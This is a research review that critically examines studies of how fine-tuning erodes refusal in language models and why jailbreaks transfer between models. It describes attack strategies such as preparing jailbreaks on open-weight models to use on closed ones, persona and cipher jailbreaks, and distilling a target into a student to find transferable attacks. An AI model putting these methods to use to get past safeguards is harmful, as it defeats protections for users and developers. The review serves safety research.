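Finding 100 damaging examples is easier than predicting how much damage any given example will do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested the harder task. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by each score, took five subsets of 1,000 from different points in the ranking, and fine-tuned three models on each subset. If a score tracks damage, the harmfulness score should fall steadily from the first subset to the last. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly:

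| Score used for ranking | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity to harmful examples | 9.6 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 25.6 |
| Gradient similarity to harmful examples | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Self-influence and length | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Li and colleagues' filter | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' score | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

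Ranking by hidden-state similarity put the most damaging subset in the middle of the order. With gradient similarity, damage fell steadily from the highest-ranked examples to the lowest in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset. With hidden-state similarity, self-influence and the filter, it never did. The filter separated the extremes very well for Qwen, but for Llama-2-7B its highest-ranked Dolly examples did slightly less damage than its lowest-ranked ones.

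Wang and colleagues take the change to the weights from one training step and measure how far it points towards a model trained on harmful answers, minus how far it points towards a safety-trained one. This produced a steady fall in 10 of 12 tests. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because they sometimes switched to a different starting checkpoint when their first choice failed to predict the damage. They also computed the filter's score with dot products instead of cosines, which may have disadvantaged it. Even so, the earlier scores clearly do not predict damage reliably across models.

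### Avoiding conflicting gradients

A common explanation for the collapse is gradient conflict, in which training on an example pushes the weights towards harmful answers or away from refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. They ranked the examples in two ways, by gradient similarity to harmful examples and by Guan and colleagues' selection method. The table gives harmfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning. The two versions with extra safety training scored 0% before fine-tuning.

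| Starting model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful gradients | Lowest by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.20 | 52.70 | 66.67 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.00 | 54.20 | 61.82 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.40 | 54.55 | 70.61 |

In the best case, avoiding similar gradients reduced the score from 83.00% to 54.20%, leaving about two-thirds of the damage. With the other ranking, the supposedly safest examples did more damage than random ones in one of the three models. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that low-conflict and random examples do comparable damage, which a difference of 29 points does not support.

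Their experiment also can't rule out conflict as a necessary cause. The 100 examples with the least conflict may still have some, and a ranking made before fine-tuning would miss any conflict that develops during it.

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still represents harm but no longer refuses in response. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the score back to 0%, which suggests that the model had lost little. Starting each answer with an apology lowered the score from 85.70% to 34.85% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, but an apology makes a refusal more likely whatever the model represents.

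They also patched hidden states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This was almost guaranteed, because after the final layer the model only converts the state into word probabilities, so the result does not show that the failure arises in that layer.

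### Conflict that develops during training

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how fine-tuning could damage refusal without any conflict at the start. It requires three conditions:

1. Refusal is very sensitive to changes in the weights along a few directions and barely sensitive to changes along the others.
2. The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
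3. As the weights change, the gradient turns towards those directions.

For example, suppose a model has one weight a for the new task and one weight s for safety, both starting at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −a − 0.2as

At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training increases a without changing s. But as a grows, increasing s reduces the loss more, so training soon begins to increase s too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about 0.1t². If the damage to refusal is 50s², it grows from about 0.5 at t = 1 to about 8 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

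Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under the three conditions, the weights' movement along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t² early in training. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. It could therefore look like a sudden collapse even though it builds up smoothly. This growth would also explain why filtering out conflicting gradients at the start gives incomplete protection, although Guo and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

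There is good evidence for the first condition. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity in the models they examined. Guo and colleagues found that the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. But the condition the theory depends on most, which concerns how the gradient changes direction during training, remains untested. Springer and colleagues did not measure this change because doing so takes too much computation.

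They describe the damage as inevitable under these conditions, but they count any departure from the original model's behaviour on the alignment data as damage, even if the model doesn't become less safe. Li and colleagues' lowest-scoring examples, for instance, changed the model and made it safer.

Springer and colleagues argue that similarity between datasets is a poor guide to the damage. They propose an overlap score instead,

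overlap = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW is the change in the weights and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive refusal is to each direction of change. This is closer to a causal quantity than a cosine between datasets, because it uses the change that fine-tuning actually made. For the same reason, a developer can't compute it until after fine-tuning, as with measures of drift in the hidden states.

When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, the score was generally higher for data that did more damage, such as bad medical advice, than for ordinary data. When they used LoRA instead, the relationship was much less clear. The score also did not clearly separate ordinary data from the 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their gradient similarity to harmful examples, although this kind of harmless-looking data is the most important to detect.

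## Comparing a retrained model with its original, layer by layer

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has weakened refusal usually still has the original model and can run both models on the same prompts. Researchers do this to measure drift, which is how much the hidden states at each layer differ between the two models. They often attribute the failure to the layers with the most drift. If this worked, developers would know which layers to protect the next time they train the model.

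But a layer's states can drift even if its weights have not changed, because those states include whatever earlier layers have added. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 5, which shifts the state by 0.1 along some direction. Layers 6 to 19 don't respond to that direction, but layer 20 does, and it adds a shift of 3. Drift is 0.1 up to layer 19 and about 3 afterwards, so a researcher who uses drift to locate the cause will pick layer 20. Restoring layer 20's original weights would do nothing, because they never changed. Restoring layer 5's would undo the failure, and so would overwriting the states after layer 20 with those of the original model. The layer whose weights changed, the layer where drift becomes large and the layers where an edit restores refusal can therefore all be different.

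### Safety layers

Before researchers compared retrained models in this way, some looked for "safety layers" within a single model. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, describes a small set of consecutive middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to look for safety layers. They study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. In three models, they measured the similarity between the last-token hidden states of paired prompts, using 500 pairs of two normal prompts and 500 pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. The average similarities of the two groups were nearly equal in the earliest layers and diverged in the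 middle ones. Zhang and colleagues call this gap direct evidence of safety layers, and infer that the early layers process normal and malicious requests identically.

The gap supports neither claim. The normal prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so the mixed pairs also differ in source and style. Pairing Alpaca prompts with harmless prompts from another collection might produce a similar gap. Early layers could distinguish the requests by a feature too small to affect the cosine similarity. Zhou and colleagues could separate harmful from normal prompts after a few layers even in models without safety training, so the separation need not come from a safety mechanism.

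Zhang and colleagues use the cosine gap to decide which of their probe results count. Their probes were accurate in some layers and poor in others, and they argue that researchers should focus on accuracy in the safety layers. Their training method reduced over-refusal in Llama 3 8B from 40% to 25% of test prompts, but they chose middle layers for it based on earlier work, so this result does not test the cosine gap. Li and colleagues chose the layer for their data filter more directly, by its effect on refusals.

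### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so some drift is harmless. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried to isolate the drift that matters for safety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, mostly in maths and code. The harmfulness score on 300 requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model, but did not rise in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

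At every layer, Zhu and colleagues computed the CKA between the original and fine-tuned models, once on the 300 harmful prompts and once on 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then divided one CKA distance by the other:

drift ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the states for harmful prompts changed more. These are the results for the 3B model, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0:

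| Layers | Drift ratio | CKA distance on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | 1.20–2.21 | 0.011–0.034 |
| 12–16 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.049–0.071 |
| 17–19 | 1.02–1.49 | 0.055–0.063 |
| 20–26 | 1.45–2.27 | 0.080–0.225 |
| 27–32 | 1.09–1.22 | 0.257–0.465 |
| 33–35 | 1.02–1.05 | 0.482–0.541 |

Zhu and colleagues call layers 20 to 26 the safety-decision layers, but the average ratio is higher in layers 2 to 6 (2.07) than in layers 20 to 26 (1.84). They set the early layers aside as noise because their absolute drift was tiny. A ratio of two tiny numbers is unstable, but their tables give no margins of error. A change with a small CKA distance can also matter, because CKA can stay near 1 when a model loses a feature that refusal depends on.

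Subtracting the two distances, which avoids dividing by tiny numbers, also puts the peak inside the named layers and so gives some support to the choice of layers. The peak is at layer 23 in the 3B model and at layer 18 in the 7B model, where the named layers are 15 to 19. Choosing by absolute drift on harmful prompts would instead select the final layer in both models.

The ratio also depends on how varied each set of prompts is. Suppose the original states vary along a single direction, with a variance of 20 for harmless prompts and 10 for harmful ones, and fine-tuning adds unrelated variation to both, with a variance of 5 along a new direction. The CKA distance is then 0.030 for the harmless prompts and 0.106 for the harmful ones, a ratio of 3.5, although both sets changed equally. Harmful prompts may well be less varied than Alpaca, which covers many kinds of tasks. A harmless set with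 an equally narrow range would be a better comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes at each layer. After fine-tuning, one could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy. The other, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. In their introduction, they go further and say that the refusal rate itself was at chance, but the 3B model still refused about 80% of the harmful requests.

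The second probe may have failed because it read the state too early. After fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote a chain of reasoning before 46% of its answers to harmful requests. Of those answers, 41.7% were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest. Whether the model complies may often be determined during this reasoning, after the end of the prompt.

### Penalising the drift

Zhu and colleagues went on to intervene. They computed a direction s, of length 1, from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to the same harmful requests. The drift along it at each layer is

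d = (state in fine-tuned model − state in original model) · s

They then repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty on the average of d² over chosen layers. The training examples were still harmless.

| Model | Layers penalised | Harmfulness score | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original model | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| 3B | None | 20.3 | 57.9 |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3 | 46.0 |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7 | 62.8 |
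| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0 | 69.6 |
| 7B | Original model | 13.3 | 79.5 |
| 7B | None | 25.3 | 76.5 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3 | 79.4 |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3 | 79.1 |

The penalty can clearly restore refusal in these two models, but the evidence that the drift ratio identifies the right layers is much weaker. In the 3B model, penalising the named layers prevented only 5 of the 61 harmful answers. Penalising only layers 20 and 21, which leaves out the peak at layer 23, prevented 18, but accuracy on safety questions fell sharply.

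Zhu and colleagues found that drift persisted beyond layer 26, so they extended the penalty. Their stated rule was to include all neighbouring layers with a ratio above 1, which by their figures means layers 17 to 35. They left out layers 33 to 35 because the ratios there were close to 1. They also left out layer 18, although its ratio of 1.31 is higher than any in layers 27 to 32, because the refusal probe had only just become more accurate than guessing there. Its accuracy in the original model was 92.3%, compared with 91.7% for guessing, a difference of about two prompts in 300.

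In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layers with ratios below 1 raised the harmfulness score by 8 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary at 1 is functionally significant. But in the 3B model, changing only the strength of the penalty shifted the score by about as much, from 10.3% at a strength of 0.05 to 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. With one training run per setting, the 8-point difference is weak evidence that the choice of layers matters.

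They did not try the penalty on early layers, on randomly chosen layers or along a random direction. Even if they had, the penalty would also have affected other layers, because the state at layer 20 depends on the weights of all the layers before it. For example, penalising only layers 20 and 21 reduced the drift at layer 8 from −1.21 to −0.01.

The drift was also sometimes towards refusal. In layers 19 to 32 of the 3B model, where the penalty worked, fine-tuning had moved the states towards refusal by an average of 0.68. The penalty therefore did more than reverse a general movement away from refusal. Zhu and colleagues found that drift correlated with the change in harmfulness across prompts, at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. They conclude that responses became less safe on prompts whose states moved further from refusal. But they define movement away from refusal as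 negative, so a positive correlation means the opposite, unless they subtracted the new harmfulness ratings from the old ones.

In the 7B model, the penalty seems to have worked mainly by suppressing the reasoning format. The share of answers with a chain of reasoning fell from 60% to 18%, but the harmful share of those answers barely changed, from 39% to 42%. In the 3B model, every answer included reasoning after the penalty was applied, and the harmful share fell from 42% to 10%. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a local account of the penalty, not a general causal explanation of safety.

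### Restoring the refusal direction

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used a more targeted intervention. They compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had stopped refusing harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or removal of the refusal direction. All of these models were rated close to the maximum for harmfulness.

The researchers compared each model with its original at every layer, using linear CKA and RSA on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then tried to repair the models. For each prompt, they took the component along the original model's refusal direction v in both models and computed

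repaired state = state + λ × (original component − current component) × v

With λ = 1, this restores the component exactly and leaves the rest of the state alone. If the component was 8 in the original model and is now 1, the repair adds 7. Kabir and Tiganj tried different layers and values of λ, and used random directions as a control. The pattern was the same in both model families:

| How the model lost refusal | Overall similarity to the original | Component along the refusal direction | Best repair |
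|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lowest | Weaker than after reinforcement learning | Almost no effect |
| Reinforcement learning | Highest | Largely intact | Partial |
| Direct removal | In between | Almost gone | Strong |

After reinforcement learning, the model's internal states stayed close to the original's in early layers and diverged mainly in later ones. Supervised fine-tuning changed the states the most, and throughout the network. After direct removal, Qwen's states followed much the same pattern as after reinforcement learning but diverged more in deep layers. Llama's began to diverge in much earlier layers.

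Overall similarity to the original model did not predict how well the repair worked. The models trained with reinforcement learning were closest to their originals, but restoring the component helped them less than it helped the models without the direction. One reason is that they had lost less of the component. If it has fallen only from 8 to 7 and the model complies anyway, restoring the missing 1 may not make much difference.

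The strong repair after direct removal is unsurprising, because it puts back just what was taken out, but it is a useful check that the method can work. The result after supervised fine-tuning is more informative, because restoring the component did almost nothing, even at the best layer and strength. This suggests that later layers no longer respond to the component as they did. These models had lost part of it, so a researcher who measured only that loss might have blamed it for the safety failure.

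After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's score on a test of school maths fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so much of its drift may reflect general damage that has nothing to do with refusal. Qwen's score fell only from 83.8% to 74.6%, but the repair failed on Qwen too. Kabir and Tiganj warn that they did not match the training settings or repeat the training with other random seeds. They call the similarity scores and the repair test descriptive, and say these do not establish whether a model has kept or lost its safety representations.

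Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to consider whether a request was safe before answering, and rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the rating for reinforcement-trained Qwen dropped from 5.0 to 1.0, while the rating for fine-tuned Qwen dropped only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that reinforcement learning leaves an awareness of harm that supervised fine-tuning destroys. The Llama results don't support this contrast, since the rating dropped from 5.0 to 2.7 for the reinforcement-trained model and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the fine-tuned one.

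### How often drift and behaviour change together

Drift could still be a useful warning sign if it reliably accompanied changes in behaviour. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested this for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) and power-seeking. They trained four models on maths or programming and measured how far apart the average states for positive and negative examples of each concept were:

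separation ratio = distance between averages after training / distance before training

A ratio below 1 means the averages have moved closer together. Across trained models and checkpoints, changes in this separation correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlation was 0.81 for refusal, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.92. In absolute value, the correlations ranged from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Separation accounts for about 66% of the variation in refusal, 32% in coordination and 90% in power-seeking (the squared correlations).

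The correlations were negative for sycophancy and power-seeking. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score may be reversed. The first explanation cannot work, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one counts as positive. Because some correlations are negative, a developer who used separation as a warning sign would have to know for each concept whether a rise or a fall was bad.

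The correlations may also partly reflect the amount of training, since more training could shift the averages and change the behaviour without one causing the other. The averages and the behaviour also do not always change together. During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours got worse and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving away from those of the original model.

Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities. In two of the models, the strongest penalty reduced the average change in behaviour from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, and the separation of several concepts moved back towards its original value. Because the penalty acts on the model's output, it can affect both behaviour and separation without one causing the other.

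The purpose of the training also matters. When Elcock and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach maths and programming, both the behaviour and the separation of concepts stayed close to the original. Kabir and Tiganj's models also stayed comparatively close to the originals after reinforcement learning, but they complied with harmful requests, so low drift does not show that a model is still safe.

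### When the choice of layer is a finding

Even an intervention that locates something in a model may not show where to edit it. Causal tracing, for example, disrupts a model's hidden states, then restores them at one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that tracing results gave no insight into which layer to edit to replace a stored fact with a new one. For one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

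Some layers may be good places to edit regardless of what the model computes there. Edits against jailbreaks also tend to work best in the middle layers. If a measure of drift peaks in those layers and an edit succeeds there, the two results may have unrelated causes.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse question, whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In the layer 5 example it would not, because replacing the states after layer 10, 20 or 30 with the original model's would restore refusal every time, even though only layer 5's weights had changed.

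A choice of layer is a finding if the researchers fix the rule for choosing it before they see the results of the edits, and if the same edit works less well at other layers across repeated runs. Otherwise it is a free choice, like the strength of a penalty. Zhu and colleagues used the drift ratio to make their choice for the 7B model before they tried the penalty, but they revised their choice for the 3B model after the first one failed. Kabir and Tiganj searched over layers and reported the best repair, which makes the failure after supervised fine-tuning more convincing and the successes less so. Elcock and colleagues chose the layer where positive and negative examples of a concept were easiest to separate. That choice does not depend on how behaviour changed, so it should not have inflated their correlations, but they would still need to check whether other layers gave similar results.

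Zhu and colleagues tried three of the 666 possible blocks of consecutive layers in the 36-layer 3B model. They could compare the successful block of 14 layers with 14 early layers, with 14 layers chosen at random, and with the same block penalised along a random direction. A penalised run of the 3B model took about four hours on one graphics processor, so running each of these four versions five times would take about 80 hours.

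## Jailbreaks that transfer between models

Researchers also compare models that weren't derived from one another, to explain why a jailbreak written for one model often works on another. An attacker can therefore prepare a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then use it on a closed one, whose developer might ban anyone who made repeated attempts. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue that jailbreaks transfer because models represent their inputs in similar ways. The version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which is a stronger claim.

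### Measuring transfer and similarity

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They used a public benchmark that applies 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and helpful). A prompt's strength on a model is its average score, and its success is its highest score. A single answer would have been unreliable, since the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

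To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless Alpaca prompts through every model and took the hidden state at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. They linked each prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share, divided by the number of links found in either. If two models share a fraction s of their links, their similarity is s / (2 − s), so a similarity of 0.28 means they share about 44 of every 100 neighbours.

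To measure transfer between two models, they call one the source and the other the target, and count a prompt as breaking the target if its success there is at least 0.5. The transfer AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that does not. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target. For each pair, they average the two AUROCs obtained by using each model as the source.

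The AUROC can be high even when most jailbreaks fail to transfer. Suppose 1,000 prompts break the source, and only the strongest 100 break the target. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but 90% of the source's jailbreaks fail on the target. The AUROC can also be high just because some types of jailbreak are better than others. If a few types break nearly every model and the rest break almost none, a jailbreak's strength on one model will predict its success on another, however different the two models are.

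### Twenty models and 190 pairs

Transfer AUROC tended to rise with similarity. No highly similar pair transferred poorly, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well, so this kind of similarity isn't necessary for transfer. It might be sufficient, but similarities above 0.5 were rare, so there were few pairs to test this on. If a fifth of all pairs transferred poorly regardless of similarity, ten independent pairs would still all transfer well about 11% of the time.

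The pairs are also not independent. Angell and colleagues refer to 380 pairs, but that counts each pair once in each direction. Both measures are symmetric, so there are 190 distinct pairs. Each model appears in 19 of them, so a single unusual model can shift a tenth of the points. There are 57 pairs within families and 133 between families. Models in the same family often share training data and may have had similar safety training, which could raise both similarity and transfer without either affecting the other. Angell (2026) pointed out in a talk about the work that pairs from different families were less similar. A simple check would be whether the trend holds among the 133 cross-family pairs.

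Angell and colleagues found a much tighter trend among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and inferred that the relationship gets stronger with scale. But only six of their models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B. A few pairs of closely related models could produce most of that trend.

They also chose the layer because it predicted transfer best, which inflates the correlation by an unknown amount. Angell recalled that the layer was probably the only setting they varied, and that they had not experimented much with alternatives such as CKA. A permutation test could account for the choice of layer and the overlap between pairs, but not for the effect of model family. Researchers would shuffle the models' names in the similarity tables, pick the best layer again, and record the correlation. They would repeat this thousands of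 times to see how often the shuffled tables produce a correlation at least as strong as the original.

Angell called the correlation loose and said that similarity may be a proxy for the real cause. An audience member objected that Llama would have almost the same hidden states for harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but would refuse very different requests. Angell conceded that one could construct such a case, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but similarity on harmless prompts still isn't a full explanation, because refusal training can change which jailbreaks work while hardly affecting that similarity.

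### Calibrating similarity against chance

The similarities are far above chance. With 100 neighbours and 10,000 prompts, unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours, for a similarity of 0.005. Gröger and colleagues use their shuffling test to correct any similarity score for chance. They find the threshold τ that only, say, 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. Scores below τ become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match stays at 1:

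calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

This would barely change a similarity of 0.28, since τ would be close to 0.005.

Calibration matters more for CKA because wide hidden states inflate the score. Even with 10,000 prompts, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a CKA of 0.45 for unrelated states with 8,192 coordinates, the width of Llama 70B, and 0.09 for unrelated states with 1,024. Large models could therefore seem more alike than small ones even if all their states were unrelated.

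Reporting the best score over all pairs of layers also favours deep models, unless researchers calibrate for that choice too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrating a best-layer score can reverse a trend with model size without changing the hidden states or the underlying measure. It also suggests that four studies may have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they defined similarity differently. Angell and colleagues avoid both problems by using neighbour overlap and one fixed relative depth.

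Beating chance is a low bar, however. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the spread of corrected CKA when the prompts are shuffled. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is

√(2 / (m(m − 3)))

for m prompts, or about 0.00014 for 10,000. A corrected CKA of 0.001 would be seven standard deviations above chance and still mean almost nothing. Two models might also share neighbours for dull reasons, since any competent language model is likely to put requests for translations near one another. A more useful baseline for jailbreak transfer would be the overlap one gets by grouping the prompts according to the words they contain.

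### Transfer without shared representations

Jailbreaks can transfer well between models with dissimilar embeddings, because a text jailbreak only needs both models to respond to text in the same way. Suppose a prompt has an alarm level a and a length b, and two models refuse whenever a is positive. Model 1 stores (a, b) and uses the first number to decide whether to refuse. Model 2 stores (100b, a) and uses the second. Length dominates the distances in Model 2, so a prompt's nearest neighbours may differ between the two models. But a rewording that lowers a from 2 to −1 gets past both.

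Unlike an attack on the input, an attack on the hidden states may not transfer. Subtracting 3 from the first stored number makes Model 1 comply, but in Model 2 it only changes the record of length. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this difference for a simple pair of networks that compute the same function through different representations. It also describes attacks on the hidden states of language models that worked on the targeted model but failed on others. For models that process images as well as text, attacks on the hidden states could transfer, but only when the models' geometries were sufficiently aligned.

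The later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this to explain why image jailbreaks rarely transfer between such models. Each model converts images into vectors in its own way, so an altered image behaves much like an attack on hidden states. If this is right, shared geometry matters most for attacks of that kind. But the 10,329 prompts in Angell and colleagues' benchmark are all text.

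### Training one model on another's answers

To test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, rather than only correlating with transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on answers written by another, the teacher. The student was the source model and the teacher was the target. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal. The teacher received no harmful requests during distillation.

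Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of common neighbours rose from about 44% to 59%. Distilling Llama-3.1-8B into Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Llama-3.2 3B, raised similarity by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family, such as from an 8B Llama model to a 3B one, hardly changed it. Angell and colleagues suggest that models in the same family are already about as similar as their capacity allows.

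The size of these increases is hard to interpret because the 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity also come from Alpaca, so the students had already trained on the teacher's answers to those prompts. The increases might be smaller on new prompts.

Transfer rose in all three pairs as well, but Angell and colleagues now measured it differently. They took the benchmark prompts whose strength on the student was above a threshold, and averaged their success on the teacher:

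transfer = average success on the teacher, over prompts that are strong on the student

Distillation changes neither the teacher nor the prompts, so each prompt's success on the teacher stays the same apart from sampling noise. Transfer can therefore rise only if distillation changes which prompts are strong on the student.

Transfer can rise without the student becoming more like the teacher in any deeper sense. Suppose 313 prompts of one type and 600 others are strong on the student, and that the first type has an average success of 0.05 on the teacher and the others 0.50. Transfer, the average over all 913 prompts, is then 0.35. If the student learns to resist the first type, those prompts drop out of the average and transfer rises to 0.50, although the student responds to the other 600 exactly as before.

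Something like this happened in one pair. Angell described a persona jailbreak that worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B. After Qwen was fine-tuned on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse these prompts. It may have picked up Llama's resistance, as the shared-representation account predicts, or the added refusals may have made it more cautious. An audience member asked whether a different teacher, or any fine-tuning, would have had the same effect, and Angell said he didn't have enough evidence to tell.

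The timing also fits the explanation poorly. Similarity jumped early and then levelled off, while Angell and colleagues describe transfer as increasing throughout distillation. They acknowledge that the two curves do not match exactly, and suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it means the similarity they measured cannot explain the later increase in transfer.

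In a second test, Angell and colleagues ran an automated search for new prompts that jailbreak the student, once before distillation and once on the best checkpoint afterwards. Prompts found on the distilled student worked better on the teacher than those found before distillation, at every strength threshold. This test is more convincing than the first because the attacks are tailored to each version of the student. But the search was designed to draw out compliant answers in the student's own words, which would resemble the teacher's after distillation. The prompts may therefore have worked better on the teacher only because they invite answers in its style.

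A student can also inherit a teacher's traits from harmless data, an effect called subliminal learning. Angell compared his set-up to an experiment in which a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to love owls too. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the size of the effect in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered two teachers to different degrees and trained students only on the teachers' harmless answers. If a weakness to certain jailbreaks can pass from teacher to student in this way, transfer could increase alongside similarity without depending on it.

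I trust the proposed explanation less than the practical finding that distilling a teacher model into a student makes the student a better stand-in for the teacher when searching for jailbreaks.

### Separating similarity from imitation

Distillation changes a student's style, knowledge and willingness to comply together with its similarity to the teacher. To separate these, researchers could train three more copies of each student, with the same prompts and the same number of training steps:

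1. One copy learns from a third model of similar ability, with the same refusals added. If it becomes just as good a source of jailbreaks for the original target, the identity of the teacher doesn't matter.
2. One copy learns from the target's answers, with a penalty that keeps its neighbour overlap with the target at the starting level. If transfer still rises, the measured similarity is not needed.
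3. One copy learns to arrange harmless prompts as the target does, with a penalty that keeps its answers close to those it gave before. If transfer rises here, similarity has an effect that imitation cannot explain.

The third copy is the most informative and the hardest to train. Training it should be possible in principle, since Davari and colleagues reshaped a network's CKA map with little loss of accuracy. Neighbour overlap can be raised in different ways, so the result would need to hold for more than one of them. The researchers should measure similarity on prompts absent from training. They should measure transfer on all 10,329 jailbreaks, using the AUROC, so that the result cannot come from a change in which prompts count as strong.

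Similarity barely changed in the within-family runs, so they are already close to the second copy. If transfer still rose in those runs, something other than similarity must have raised it.

The abstract of the ICLR version does not mention such a control. It says that distillation "systematically increases transfer", whereas the earlier paper said that the induced similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract still concludes that transfer is a consequence of aligned representations. It also adds a comparison between types of attack. Persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of a request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes this difference to natural language using representations that models share.

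A simpler explanation is that some kinds of jailbreak work on more models than others. Suppose persona prompts break 60% of models and ciphers break 5%, and that success on one model is independent of success on another. A persona prompt that breaks one model would then break the next 60% of the time, while a cipher would do so only 5% of the time. Ciphers may fail because models can't read them. In an example from Angell's talk, a model was asked for malware in words with the vowels removed. It misunderstood the request and explained an ordinary tool for logging in to another computer.

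### Ranking models without explaining them

A similarity score can be useful without an explanation if it only has to predict. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, use hidden states to rank models by safety, as a cheap substitute for red teaming, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers. Their method generates no text:

1. Run the model on harmless prompts and find the main directions along which its hidden states vary.
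2. Follow the last-token state as a conversation or prompt gets longer, and measure the angle between its movement and the direction that leads straight away from the harmless states.
3. Compare the distribution of these angles for jailbreaks with the distribution for harmless prompts. The less the two overlap, the higher the separability score.

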